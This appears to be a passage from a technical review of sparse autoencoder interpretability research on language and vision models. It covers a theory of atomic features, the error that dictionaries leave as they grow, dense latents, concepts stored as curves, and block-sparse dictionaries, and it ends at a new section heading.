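*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) tries to explain why some latents recur and others do not. It starts from one postulate, a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis. A model has a fixed list of M directions, called atoms, and represents every input exactly as a sum of at most K of them, each with a positive strength. The postulate also requires that no combination of up to 2K atoms comes close to canceling out, which ensures that the strengths can be worked out from the activation.

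Their uniqueness theorem compares this list with any other dictionary that also reproduces every activation exactly. Such a dictionary cannot use fewer than K latents per input, and if it has fewer than M latents, it must use at least 2K of them on some input. For example, if there were 1 million atoms with 100 active at a time, a dictionary with even one latent fewer would need at least 200 on some inputs. A dictionary of the same size and sparsity must contain the same latents, though possibly in a different order. Older theorems had established only this last case.

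The theorem requires every set of K atoms to occur together, with strengths so varied that no finite number of lower-dimensional slices contains them all. No finite collection of texts can literally satisfy this condition, so the theorem describes an ideal case. Features in a hierarchy also violate it, because a child never occurs without its parent.

Real dictionaries are much smaller than the full list of atoms and reconstruct activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues prove that as such dictionaries grow, they recover more and more of the atoms, starting with the most common, which they call the recovery principle. They illustrate it with someone who has a tiny vocabulary and sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. The word "sidewalktree" would describe this scene in one word instead of two. But a tree on its own would then take two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", and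 a sidewalk on its own would need yet another word. The ordinary words "tree" and "sidewalk" can describe all three scenes.

This argument requires trees and sidewalks to appear apart often enough. It also assumes a limit on the number of words per scene rather than a reward for using fewer. Someone who nearly always saw the two together and wanted the shortest average description would keep "sidewalktree". So the recovery principle can hold even though the sparsity objective often favors merging and absorption. A TopK SAE has a fixed limit, but the theory applies only if that limit matches the true K.

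The theorem guarantees recovery of an atom if it is common enough compared with everything the dictionary has to leave out:

```
p_i ≥ C · T(m)
```

Here p_i is how often atom i occurs, T(m) is the sum of these frequencies for all atoms beyond the m most common, and C is an unknown constant. The guarantee is weak. If an atom's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, a dictionary of 4,096 latents is guaranteed to recover only about 64 atoms, times a constant. If frequency is inversely proportional to rank, as is roughly true of words, the guarantee covers almost no atoms. In Peng and colleagues' simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share of atoms than is guaranteed.

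A separate theorem covers families of one parent and two children. In a large enough dictionary, one latent fires whenever the parent is present and another latent fires for each child. This is compatible with the absorption results because the theorem assumes that a child is sometimes stronger than its parent. An absorbing dictionary would have to give the parent latent a strength of a − b, where a is the parent's strength and b the child's. That value is negative when the child is stronger, and latents cannot be negative. If children are always weaker than their parents, the theorem does not rule out absorption.

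### Three tests on embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million of these vectors and used a matching threshold of 0.7.

The theory predicts that many latents in a small dictionary will have matches in every larger one. Of the 4,096-latent dictionaries' latents, 73 percent had a match in all five larger dictionaries for Google's Gemini embedding model, and 69 percent did for Nvidia's Nemotron model. Matching by activations instead of directions gave 60 and 66 percent. The Gemini results also allow a comparison with a change of random seed:

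| Latents | k | Matched in a second run of the same size | Matched in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

At 32,768 latents, changing the size reduced agreement only slightly more than changing the seed did. Latents that fired more often were also more likely to persist, as the recovery principle predicts.

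A second prediction is that dictionaries trained on different data will share the atoms that are common in both datasets. Peng and colleagues trained 16,384-latent dictionaries on five mixtures of texts, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26 and 59 percent of latents matched across mixtures. In most comparisons, no principal components (the directions along which data vary most) matched, and the highest match rate was 15 percent. Principal components are an easy baseline to beat, because they have to be at right angles to one another and depend on the exact mix of texts. One of the five mixtures contained all the texts of the other four, which may have raised some of the overlaps.

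The third prediction is that parent features vanish in medium-sized dictionaries and return in larger ones. With one latent, a dictionary can represent cats and dogs by a single "pet" direction. With two, the best choice is pet-plus-cat and pet-plus-dog, combined directions that Peng and colleagues call molecules, and no latent fires for both animals. With three, it can have separate latents for pet, cat and dog.

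They found this pattern for words starting with "a". In the 512-latent dictionary, the best latent for the letter fired on 96 percent of words starting with "ab". This fell to 24 percent in the 2,048-latent dictionary and was back at 95 percent in the largest. But k had also risen with dictionary size, from 32 to 128. When Peng and colleagues used a k of 128 throughout, the dip disappeared, so the parent probably vanished because k was too low. This agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that too small an L0 mixes features. The changing k is also a problem for the first test, because the theory assumes the same k at every size. Peng and colleagues raised k to 128 for the 4,096-latent dictionaries and left the larger ones unchanged, some with a k of 64. The share of persistent latents then fell to 59 percent for Gemini and 64 percent for Nemotron.

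The results are hard to reconcile with the view that latents are specific to one dictionary size or one set of training data. They are weaker evidence for atoms, because the theory does not predict how many latents should match. The large unmatched shares therefore do not contradict it, but a lower match rate would not have contradicted it either. A threshold of 0.7 can also count a molecule as a match for one of its atoms, as in the absorption example.

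Embedding models may also be an unusually favorable case. Their developers train them so that simple comparisons between vectors reflect meaning, which may encourage a linear structure. The hidden layers of a text generator must support many later computations, and Peng and colleagues have not yet tested the theory there. A stricter test would use the residual stream, keep k fixed as the dictionary grows, and set a threshold high enough to tell atoms from molecules.

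## What dictionaries leave unexplained as they grow

A dictionary's error is x − x̂, the activation minus its reconstruction. If the theory of atomic features is right, this error comes from features too rare to have a latent yet, and it will approach zero as dictionaries grow. If part of every activation is dense or curved, some error will remain at any size that anyone can train.

### Measuring the cost of the remainder

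Researchers measure the size of the remainder as the share of variance unexplained, which is the remainder's average squared length divided by the average squared error of always guessing the average activation. Because a network may hardly use some parts of an activation, they also measure how much the model's prediction loss rises when x̂ replaces x. This loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

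Many papers convert the rise into a score called loss recovered, which compares it with the damage from setting the activation to zero:

```
loss recovered = 1 − (loss with x̂ − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)
```

Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the reconstruction raises it to 2.2, and replacing the activations with zeros raises it to 12. The score is then 98 percent. Zeros are an easy baseline to beat, since assigning equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would give a loss of only 10.8.

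The same rise of 0.2 looks much worse when measured in training compute. If a tenfold increase in training compute lowers the loss by 0.2, then a rise of 0.2 leaves the model predicting only as well as one trained with 10 percent of the compute. This is how the 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4 could recover 98.2 percent of the loss but only 10 percent of the pretraining compute, although it replaced the activation at a single layer.

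The compute figure is also more relevant to interpretability researchers. Much of a language model's low loss comes from common, easy predictions, so a dictionary could miss a large share of the features and raise the loss by only a fraction of a unit. Tracing a computation through the network requires dictionaries at several layers, and their errors can add up.

However, the conversion requires the losses of similar models trained with less compute. Outsiders often lack these losses, so the compute figure is hard to work out for most published dictionaries.

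Leaving more variance unexplained doesn't always disturb a model's predictions more. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares transcoders with a subset of a model's own MLP neurons plus a trained linear correction. The neurons left much more variance unexplained than the transcoders did, but disturbed the model's predictions less. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs therefore seems to matter little for the model's behavior.

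Variance explained can also overstate how well a dictionary reconstructs a model's activations. Some models produce massive activations, a few entries on a few tokens that are far larger than all the others. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction carried 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. SAEs reconstruct this direction almost perfectly, so the total variance explained hides their errors elsewhere. If the direction's share of the variance is w, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported unexplained share. The SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Across the models, the unexplained share outside the direction ranged from 12 to 33 percent.

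### Scaling laws and the error floor

A scaling law is a formula for how error falls as a dictionary grows. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a later version of Anthropic's 2024 study of its model Claude 3 Sonnet, reports that the training loss falls roughly as a power of the compute spent on the dictionary. Gao and colleagues considered this a poor basis for comparing dictionaries, because more latents make a low error easier to reach whether or not the latents are any good. They also trained dictionaries of each size until the error stopped improving, and fitted this formula to the results for GPT-4, with n latents of which k are active:

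```
error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 log k − 0.017 log n − 0.042 log k log n)
        + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 log k)
```

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second, the floor, does not depend on n. With k = 32, the formula gives these shares of variance unexplained:

| Latents | Shrinking part | Floor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 22% | 20% | 42% |
| 16 million | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 5% | 20% | 25% |
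| 1 trillion | 2% | 20% | 22% |

The last two rows are for dictionaries far larger than those Gao and colleagues trained. Halving the part of the error that shrinks with dictionary size takes about 70 times as many latents, and by 16 million latents the floor already accounts for two thirds of the error. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* suggested that a full map of a frontier model's concepts might take billions or trillions of features. If the formula holds, even that many would leave a fifth of the variance unexplained at this k. Quadrupling the number of active latents lowers the floor only from 20 to 18 percent.

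The floor cannot be permanent, since an infinitely wide dictionary could have a latent for every possible activation. But a component that shrinks very slowly as the dictionary grows, such as unstructured noise, would look like a floor over any range researchers can test.

Rare features alone would not produce an error floor. Suppose the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and each feature needs one latent. A dictionary of N latents then learns the N most common features, and the error from the rest is proportional to N^(−α). This is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. A floor makes the line bend, and Gao and colleagues saw such a bend.

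Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, looked for the cause of the bend by comparing layers. They used all 844 residual-stream SAEs that Gemma Scope provides for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, across 68 layers. For each layer, they estimated how fast error falls as the dictionary grows. They also estimated the curvature of the activations and their intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent ways to move from one activation to nearby ones. These two properties predicted the rate in blocks of layers left out of the fit better than the layers' positions in the network did.

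Most layers had dictionaries in only two sizes, too few to tell whether the unexplained error reaches a floor or keeps declining slowly. In the six layers with at least three sizes, the estimated floor was higher where curvature and intrinsic dimension were higher. This is weak evidence because it comes from only six layers, and the larger dictionaries in Gemma Scope also had different training budgets.

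Zaher and colleagues therefore trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces whose dimension and curvature they could set separately. Dimension mostly determined how quickly the error fell as the SAEs grew, while curvature was the better predictor of the error left at the largest size. The SAEs reconstructed the flat surfaces almost perfectly, but these were easy cases because they had at most 16 dimensions and the SAEs could use 32 latents at once, enough to span them. The experiment shows that curvature can leave error that remains even in the largest SAEs, but it did not test SAEs on sums of thousands of flat, sparse features.

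### Predicting the error from the activation

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted a linear map that predicts an SAE's error from its input activation, using public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. The map explained about half of the error vector, although the share ranged from 15 to 72 percent between SAEs. A linear prediction of the error's size typically explained 70 to 95 percent of the variation. Large and small SAEs also reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly.

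A missing feature would produce linearly predictable error. If the dictionary has no latent for a feature's direction d, the feature's whole contribution ends up in the error, and a linear map can estimate it from the activation along d. The same applies to a dense direction that the SAE fails to learn. Error from curved structure, or from latents that switch on or off incorrectly, is harder for a linear map to predict.

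The part of the error that the map could not predict, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of both Gemma models as dictionaries grew more than tenfold at a fixed L0. In other layers it fell a little. The total error shrank because the predictable part did. When Engels and colleagues extended the trend, even the predictable part seemed to level off above zero, so dictionaries may also fail to learn some linear structure even as they grow.

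They then trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the predictable part, and its latents were about five percentage points harder to describe. These modest differences fit the view that the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered features. Both parts raised the prediction loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part is not harmless noise.

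The encoder could cause some of the unexplained error, because it has to choose its latents in a single step. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries but searched for a better set of active latents on each token. This reduced the total error by 3 to 5 percent and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. The result suggests that the encoder isn't the main cause, but it does less to rule out the method as a whole, because Choi and colleagues found on artificial data that better codes don't help when the dictionary itself is wrong. Nonlinear error did fall when more latents were active. If an L0 of about 60 is too low for these layers, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results suggest, part of the constant error could come from having too few active latents.

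### How one curved concept can use up a dictionary

As a dictionary grows, its new latents may also represent concepts it already covers. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points around a circle. With 24 latents instead of 4, each latent covered a narrower arc and the loss was slightly lower, but the added latents represented no new concept.

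Whether another latent reduces the total error more on a curved concept or on a new feature depends on how often each occurs. Another latent for a very common curved concept reduces the error a little on a great many tokens, while a latent for a new, rare feature reduces it a lot on very few. Michaud and colleagues assume that the error on a curved concept falls as n^(−β) when n latents cover it, and that feature frequencies follow the same power law as above. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary size N. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With β = 0.05 and α = 0.5, a dictionary ten times as large finds only about five times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved, a dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million features.

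The model ignores absorption and assumes that features occupy separate subspaces. Its two exponents are also unknown for real networks. Michaud and colleagues estimated α at 0.5 to 0.7 from how quickly the firing rates of Gemma Scope latents fall with rank, from most to least common. But the rates fell as rank to a power between −0.57 and −0.74, and their formula sets that power to −(1 + α), which implies a negative α. A negative α would suggest the harmless case, though latent firing rates don't reliably show how often the features themselves occur.

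The number of latents an SAE can use on a curved concept also depends on the concept's shape. On higher-dimensional hollow spheres, SAEs could use at least 10,000 latents. When the points also varied in distance from the center, as they would if a concept were sometimes strong and sometimes weak, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. Latents cannot be negative, so covering each axis takes two, one for each direction.

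If real SAEs were placing many latents along curves, many latents would have a neighbor pointing in almost the same direction. Michaud and colleagues found few such pairs in Gemma Scope. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a neighbor at a similarity above 0.97, but in the SAE they inspected, those neighbors never fired. An SAE for an image model had many close pairs, though these could simply be duplicates. Michaud and colleagues left the question open, but their evidence suggests that wasted latents are probably not the main explanation for the remainder in language models.

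### Latents that are active on many tokens

Dictionaries also contain dense latents, which fire on more than 10 percent of tokens. These conflict with the assumption of sparsity, and researchers long suspected that they were a by-product of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They removed the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before, so the cause lies in the activations.

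Many dense latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions, so the SAE is spending two latents on a single line. Some of these lines have a recognizable job:

- Some track how far a token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text.
- In the last layers, some raise or lower the scores of all tokens that start with a given letter.
- Others lie in directions that barely affect the next-token scores directly. Removing one such pair changed how spread out the model's predictions were, and the change was much smaller when the researchers froze a normalization step, so the model probably uses this line to adjust its confidence.

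Another group of dense latents seems to stand for whatever topic is current in a text. Pushing the activation along one of these latents' directions steered the model toward a topic from the same text. When a language model had to match the results to examples from other texts, it answered "unclear" in 53 to 80 percent of cases. A latent like this has no fixed meaning, so it fits poorly with a method that gives each latent one label. Sun and colleagues could not rule out that these latents stand for general properties that are hard to describe. Some of the other dense latents had no measurable effect.

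Dense directions also explain some of the disagreement between training runs. Delisle and Tan found that, of the 50 latents in GPT-2 whose removal did the most damage, an average of 47 had no match in another run. Many of them were partial copies of the single dominant direction. A TopK SAE can build that direction from one latent, or from several whose other components cancel out, with the same loss. Adding a small L1 penalty favors using one latent, and it raised the share of the top 50 latents that recur across runs from 6 to 95 percent.

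A dense direction can also be handled outside the dictionary. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterward, important latents became much more stable in the affected models. The error outside that direction fell by 34 percent in Qwen 2.5 7B, but by only 1 to 5 percent in the other models they tested. Most of the remaining error must therefore have another source.

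### Separating missing features from missing structure

The error curve alone is not enough to tell whether the remainder consists of rare features, because in Michaud and colleagues' bad case, error keeps falling as a power of dictionary size while the dictionary finds hardly anything new. To decide, researchers would also need to count new concepts. They would remove any dominant direction from one layer, then train dictionaries of many sizes on it at several values of L0, until each stopped improving. If rare features are missing, the error should follow a straight line on logarithmic axes, and the added latents should respond to concepts that no smaller dictionary could detect. If the missing part is dense or curved, the line should bend at every L0, or the added latents should cluster around existing ones.

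The same experiment on artificial data would show whether the method alone can produce a bend. If SAE error also levels off on data made only of sparse linear features, in realistic numbers and with realistic frequencies, the floor in GPT-4 would be weak evidence about GPT-4's structure. Without that control, the bend and the constant nonlinear error suggest some structure that sparse sums don't capture, while unlearned rare features probably account for much of the error that still shrinks as dictionaries grow.

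## Concepts represented as curves and surfaces

A single direction can't represent the order of some concepts. The days of the week repeat, colors form a wheel, and a position in a line of text can take a hundred or more values. If a network stores such a concept as a curve in activation space, an SAE can still reconstruct it but may have to split it across many latents.

### A circle divided among latents

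Suppose a network stores a concept as an angle, so that each value is a point on a circle of radius 1. An SAE has n latents with directions evenly spaced around this circle, and one is active at a time. If a point lies at an angle φ from the nearest latent's direction, the best strength for that latent is cos φ, which leaves an error of sin φ. The error is largest halfway between two neighboring latents, where φ is π/n. This maximum error, sin(π/n), is 0.38 for 8 latents and 0.10 for 32, so halving it takes about twice as many latents.

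Four latents pointing up, down, left and right could reconstruct the circle exactly, with each point activating the two on either side of it. A sparsity penalty discourages this solution because two latents are active per point and their strengths sum to 1.27 on average. When many latents divide up the circle, only one is active per point, with a strength of about 1.

A circle has no natural starting point, so rotating all n latents by the same angle gives an equally good dictionary. Two training runs can therefore return different latents even though the network is orderly. If two sets of 8 latents are half a step apart, each latent shares only half of its inputs with its closest match. The matched latents still have a cosine similarity of 0.92, so they would count as the same under the usual threshold of 0.7. Shapes that span more dimensions allow larger differences. With six latents pointing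 in both directions along the three axes of a three-dimensional space, a rotated set can contain a latent whose closest match has a similarity of only 0.58.

### Circles and counts in real models

Two coordinates could belong to two separate features rather than one two-dimensional feature. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as irreducible if no rotation and shift turns it into independent features or into features that never occur together. The latitude and longitude of a place might fail this test because they are independent, and breeds of dog might fail it because they never occur together. A circle passes because when one coordinate is at its maximum, the other has to be zero.

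To find such features, they grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions and reconstructed activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the reconstructions from three groups formed circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century, each in the right order. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on an automatic score for irreducibility. In Mistral 7B, they found circles for days and months.

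Engels and colleagues next tested whether models use the circles, giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 day questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. They then moved the activation's point on the circle to a different day or month, set the rest of the activation to its average, and measured how far the model's output shifted toward the new answer. In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day or month. GPT-2 answered only 8 day questions and 10 month questions correctly, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

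Engels and colleagues did not know why they had found so few interpretable examples. Days of the week are also an easy case for an SAE, because seven latents can reconstruct the seven points exactly. However, the list of latents does not show that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday.

The number of characters so far in a line of text is a concept with many more values. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to count the characters since the last break, compare the count with the line width, and work out whether the next word fits. In a dictionary of 10 million latents, ten responded to overlapping ranges of the count, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65.

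The researchers also averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages traced a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 percent of their variance. The researchers could change whether the model broke the line by replacing the part of an activation in those six dimensions with the average for another count.

A linear readout predicted the count with an R² of 0.985 (1 is perfect) even though the model represents the count along a curve, so a good linear readout does not show that a network stores a concept along a single line. Gurnee and colleagues explain that to keep 150 values distinguishable on a line, the model would need very long vectors for the high counts, whereas on a curve the vectors can all have similar lengths.

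A curve also makes it easier to compare the count with the line width. One attention head rotates the curve for the count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The head then attends strongly to the previous line break as the current line nears its end. If the count and the width were each represented by a single number, the head could only multiply them, and the product would not peak where they are nearly equal.

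Gurnee and colleagues say that splitting one curve into many latents puts a "complexity tax" on the explanation. But the latents also led them to the curve, and fitting a curve directly is difficult unless researchers already know which variable to look for. The team found the same family of latents in dictionaries of different sizes, which is more consistency than the circle example would suggest. A line of text has a beginning, and low counts are more common than high ones, so this curve may have distinctive points that fix where the latents go.

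### When a group of latents carries the concept

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe an activation as a sum of a few points, each on its own curve or surface. They distinguish three ways an SAE can represent such a shape:

- In capture, a small fixed group of latents reconstructs every point. The group has no more latents than the shape has dimensions, counting the dimensions of the flat space that contains it.
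- In shattering, different latents cover different parts of the shape and rarely fire together.
- In dilution, many latents with overlapping ranges fire together, and no small group is enough.

Capture is a strict standard for an ordinary SAE. Although a circle lies in a two-dimensional plane, latents cannot be negative, so the SAE needs at least three to reconstruct every point on a circle centered on zero.

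To test these definitions, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in 128 dimensions. Each sample combined four shapes. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, which captured the shapes best at a k near 4. A higher k led to dilution, and a lower k left the shapes shattered. Four of these shapes span about ten dimensions on average, so four active latents could capture them only partly.

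They then trained five SAE designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and examined concepts such as colors, ages, temperatures and dates. For each concept, they added latents one at a time, choosing whichever explained the most remaining variation. The reconstruction kept improving even when the number of latents was well above the number of dimensions the concept spans, which indicates dilution. When the concept was years, many of the latents fired on every year with the same last digit, while others carried information about the decade.

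Bhalla and colleagues argue that reading latents one at a time explains why dictionaries differ between runs, why steering (changing an activation to change the model's output) works badly with single latents, and why automated labels are often poor.

Evidence on instability comes from comparing SAEs of different designs. The latents' directions matched poorly, but their activity on the points of a given shape matched well. Some of this agreement is unavoidable, because any two dictionaries that reconstruct the same points accurately must preserve the arrangement of those points. Shapes are unlikely to explain all the differences between runs. Circles alone would produce few mismatches at a threshold of 0.7, and many unstable latents in GPT-2 stood for word fragments or punctuation.

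The argument about steering has more support. If the days lie evenly on a circle and someone steers in a straight line from Monday to Thursday, the activation halfway along is only 22 percent as far from the center as a real day's activation, so it barely represents any day. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared straight paths with paths along a curve fitted through the average activation for each value, using questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages in Llama 3.1 8B. Along the curve, the probability moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday, while on the straight path it jumped between days that are not neighbors.

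They measured how far the outputs strayed from those the model produces without steering:

| Concept | Straight path | Path along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

In the reverse test, Wurgaft and colleagues chose a natural sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths also followed the fitted curve more closely than straight lines did, with an R² of 0.77 compared with 0.42 for weekdays. The fit was weaker for ages, at 0.47 compared with 0.24. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports the same advantage for curved paths when steering a model toward a particular probability distribution. These comparisons support the geometric explanation, but none of them steers with SAE latents, so they do not test it on a dictionary.

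The argument about labels is plausible for the year latents. "Years ending in 7" may describe a latent accurately, but it omits the latent's place in a sequence that only the whole group of latents represents.

If groups carry the meaning, researchers need a way to find them. Engels and colleagues had looked for latents with similar decoder directions, but Bhalla and colleagues found that this was a poor guide, because latents that cover different parts of a curve can point in quite different directions. An Ising model worked better. This statistical model estimates whether two latents tend to switch on together or exclude each other, after accounting for the activity of all the others. It recovered groups for temperature, color and political bias, and revealed an unfamiliar one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. But the comparison of methods covered only three concepts with three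 latents each, and Bhalla and colleagues regard grouping after training as a workaround.

### Curves, magnitudes and dense codes

Researchers sometimes cite curved concepts as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis, but a curve can fit a modest extension of it. Engels and colleagues replace each feature's single strength with a short list of coordinates:

```
x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …
```

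Here f₁ holds the coordinates of one concept, and the columns of V₁ span the small subspace that contains it. The activation is still a sum of a few contributions. A circle is nonlinear only in that its points do not lie on one line, and a group of latents can describe it exactly.

A code based on magnitude is a more serious problem. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens. These networks read one token at a time and carry a single vector forward. The smallest ones gave each token one direction and marked its position in the sequence by the size of its contribution to the vector. To repeat the sequence, they output the token with the largest contribution, removed that contribution from the vector, and then did the same for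 the next token.

Suppose the first three positions have sizes 1, 0.1 and 0.01. If the token "c" appears in the third position, its total strength is 0.01, 0.11, 1.01 or 1.11, depending on whether it also appears in the other two. If it does not, the strength is 0, 0.1, 1 or 1.1. The two sets alternate, so no single cutoff can separate them. An SAE might find the direction for "c", but the strength along that direction would combine all three positions.

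Csordás and colleagues confirmed this by editing the stored sequences. In networks with 48 or 64 units, replacing the subspace that a linear code would assign to a position never produced the intended sequence. Replacing one token's vector with another's, scaled to the size associated with that position, worked 83 and 87 percent of the time, respectively. The subspace replacement worked 91 percent of the time with 512 units and every time with 1,024.

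This is a clear counterexample to the claim that networks store everything linearly, but it is weak evidence about large language models because the task was simple and networks with enough capacity used a linear code. Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, though they suggest that language models may face similar pressure because these models fit many features into a small residual stream.

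A third possibility is a dense code, in which many dimensions carry information on every token and no small set of subspaces accounts for that information. Constant activity alone does not make a code dense. The character count, for example, is active on nearly every token but occupies only six dimensions, so a single group of latents could represent it. Larger groups would not help with a dense code, because a group that spans the whole space can reconstruct any activation without explaining it. The evidence for dense codes in language models is indirect and comes mainly from the part of each activation that dictionaries leave unexplained.

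### Dictionaries built for shapes

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that every SAE design assumes something about how concepts are arranged. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from the others. TopK latents compete, so they can separate concepts by angle, but a fixed k suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE called SpaDE for concepts that flat boundaries can't separate and that differ in their number of dimensions, and it found concepts that other SAEs missed.

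SpaDE did less well on Llama 3.1 8B, where it explained about 62 percent of the variance, compared with more than 85 percent for the SAEs in Bhalla and colleagues' main experiments. SpaDE's units are points in activation space. Bhalla and colleagues prove that dictionaries that reconstruct activations as weighted averages of such points cannot separate shapes that add together. For example, if an activation contains both a day and a month, the points have to represent the 84 combinations instead of the 19 individual days and months.

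*From Directions to Regions* (2026) also replaces the sum of concepts, in this case with a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), which divides activation space into local regions that each have a few directions of variation. This suits data in which each activation belongs to one region, but not data in which several concepts add together.

Block-sparse dictionaries still represent an activation as a sum, but each term is a block of latents instead of a single latent. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) keeps the k blocks whose latent vectors are longest and allows negative latents, so one block can represent a whole color circle. The vector's length measures how strongly the concept is present, and its coordinates give the concept's value. Rotating the axes inside a block changes neither this length nor the block's contribution to the sum, so the ambiguity in the circle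 example no longer produces different units. Subspace ICA groups components on the same principle.

Fel and colleagues tested several methods on sums of known shapes. For each shape, they found the unit that best predicted its presence and measured how much of the shape's variation that unit reconstructed:

| Method | Variation reconstructed by the best unit |
|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.99 |
| Three block-sparse designs | 0.93 to 0.97 |
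| MFA, changed to add regions together | 0.88 |
| SMixAE (another grouped design), with signed latents and block selection | 0.85 |
| SMixAE, original | 0.71 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 |
| MFA, original | 0.38 |

The SAE's score is low partly because a single direction can't reconstruct a circle. The changes to MFA and SMixAE are more informative, since they suggest that adding contributions and allowing negative coordinates both matter. The data follow block sparsity's assumptions exactly, so the test doesn't show that real networks do.

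Fel and colleagues looked for evidence in a real network, InceptionV1, an image classifier with well-known neurons that detect curves at particular angles. In earlier work, SAE latents had filled the gaps between these neurons, each covering its own range of angles. Fel and colleagues found that a single block stayed active at every angle, and its coordinates represented the angle. They conclude that the many separate latents are an artifact of the SAE, not a property of the network.

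Larger blocks always improve reconstruction, so Fel and colleagues compared dictionaries by how many bits it takes to describe an activation to a fixed accuracy. Much of the saving from using blocks comes from specifying which units are active. This takes about 205 bits for 20 active blocks out of 10,000, but about 620 bits for 60 active latents out of 30,000. On the vision model DINOv3, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions, and blocks with as many as 16 dimensions used only about three of them.

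*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that one block can hold a multi-dimensional feature and that the best solution recovers that feature's subspace, though the proof considers one feature at a time. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) uses the objects in images to guide what each group learns during training.

Block-sparse methods are best understood as better sparse dictionaries. Like other sparse dictionaries, they learn without labels, use few units at a time and add the units' contributions together. An SAE is close to the special case in which every block has one dimension. Block-sparse methods do not produce a list of directions that each have one label and one strength, so researchers still have to work out what the coordinates inside each block mean.

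Steering along a fitted curve starts from a known concept, so it cannot replace a dictionary as a way to discover concepts nobody has thought of. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) removes the need to label each prompt or to know in advance whether the concept's values form a line or a circle, but it still needs a short list of words for the concept.

If block-sparse dictionaries work as well on language models as on vision models, curved concepts will be evidence against using single directions as the unit, but not against sparse dictionaries in general. Most of the evidence from real networks so far comes from vision, where angle, position and lighting vary continuously. Concepts in text may form curves and surfaces less often.

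## Representations and computations spread over several layers

Block-sparse dictionaries change the unit of description within a layer, but like ordinary SAEs they treat each layer as a separate data set. Every attention layer and MLP in a transformer adds to the same residual stream, so a concept or computation can extend over several layers. A dictionary trained on one of those layers may capture only a copy or a part of it.

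### Copies and halves

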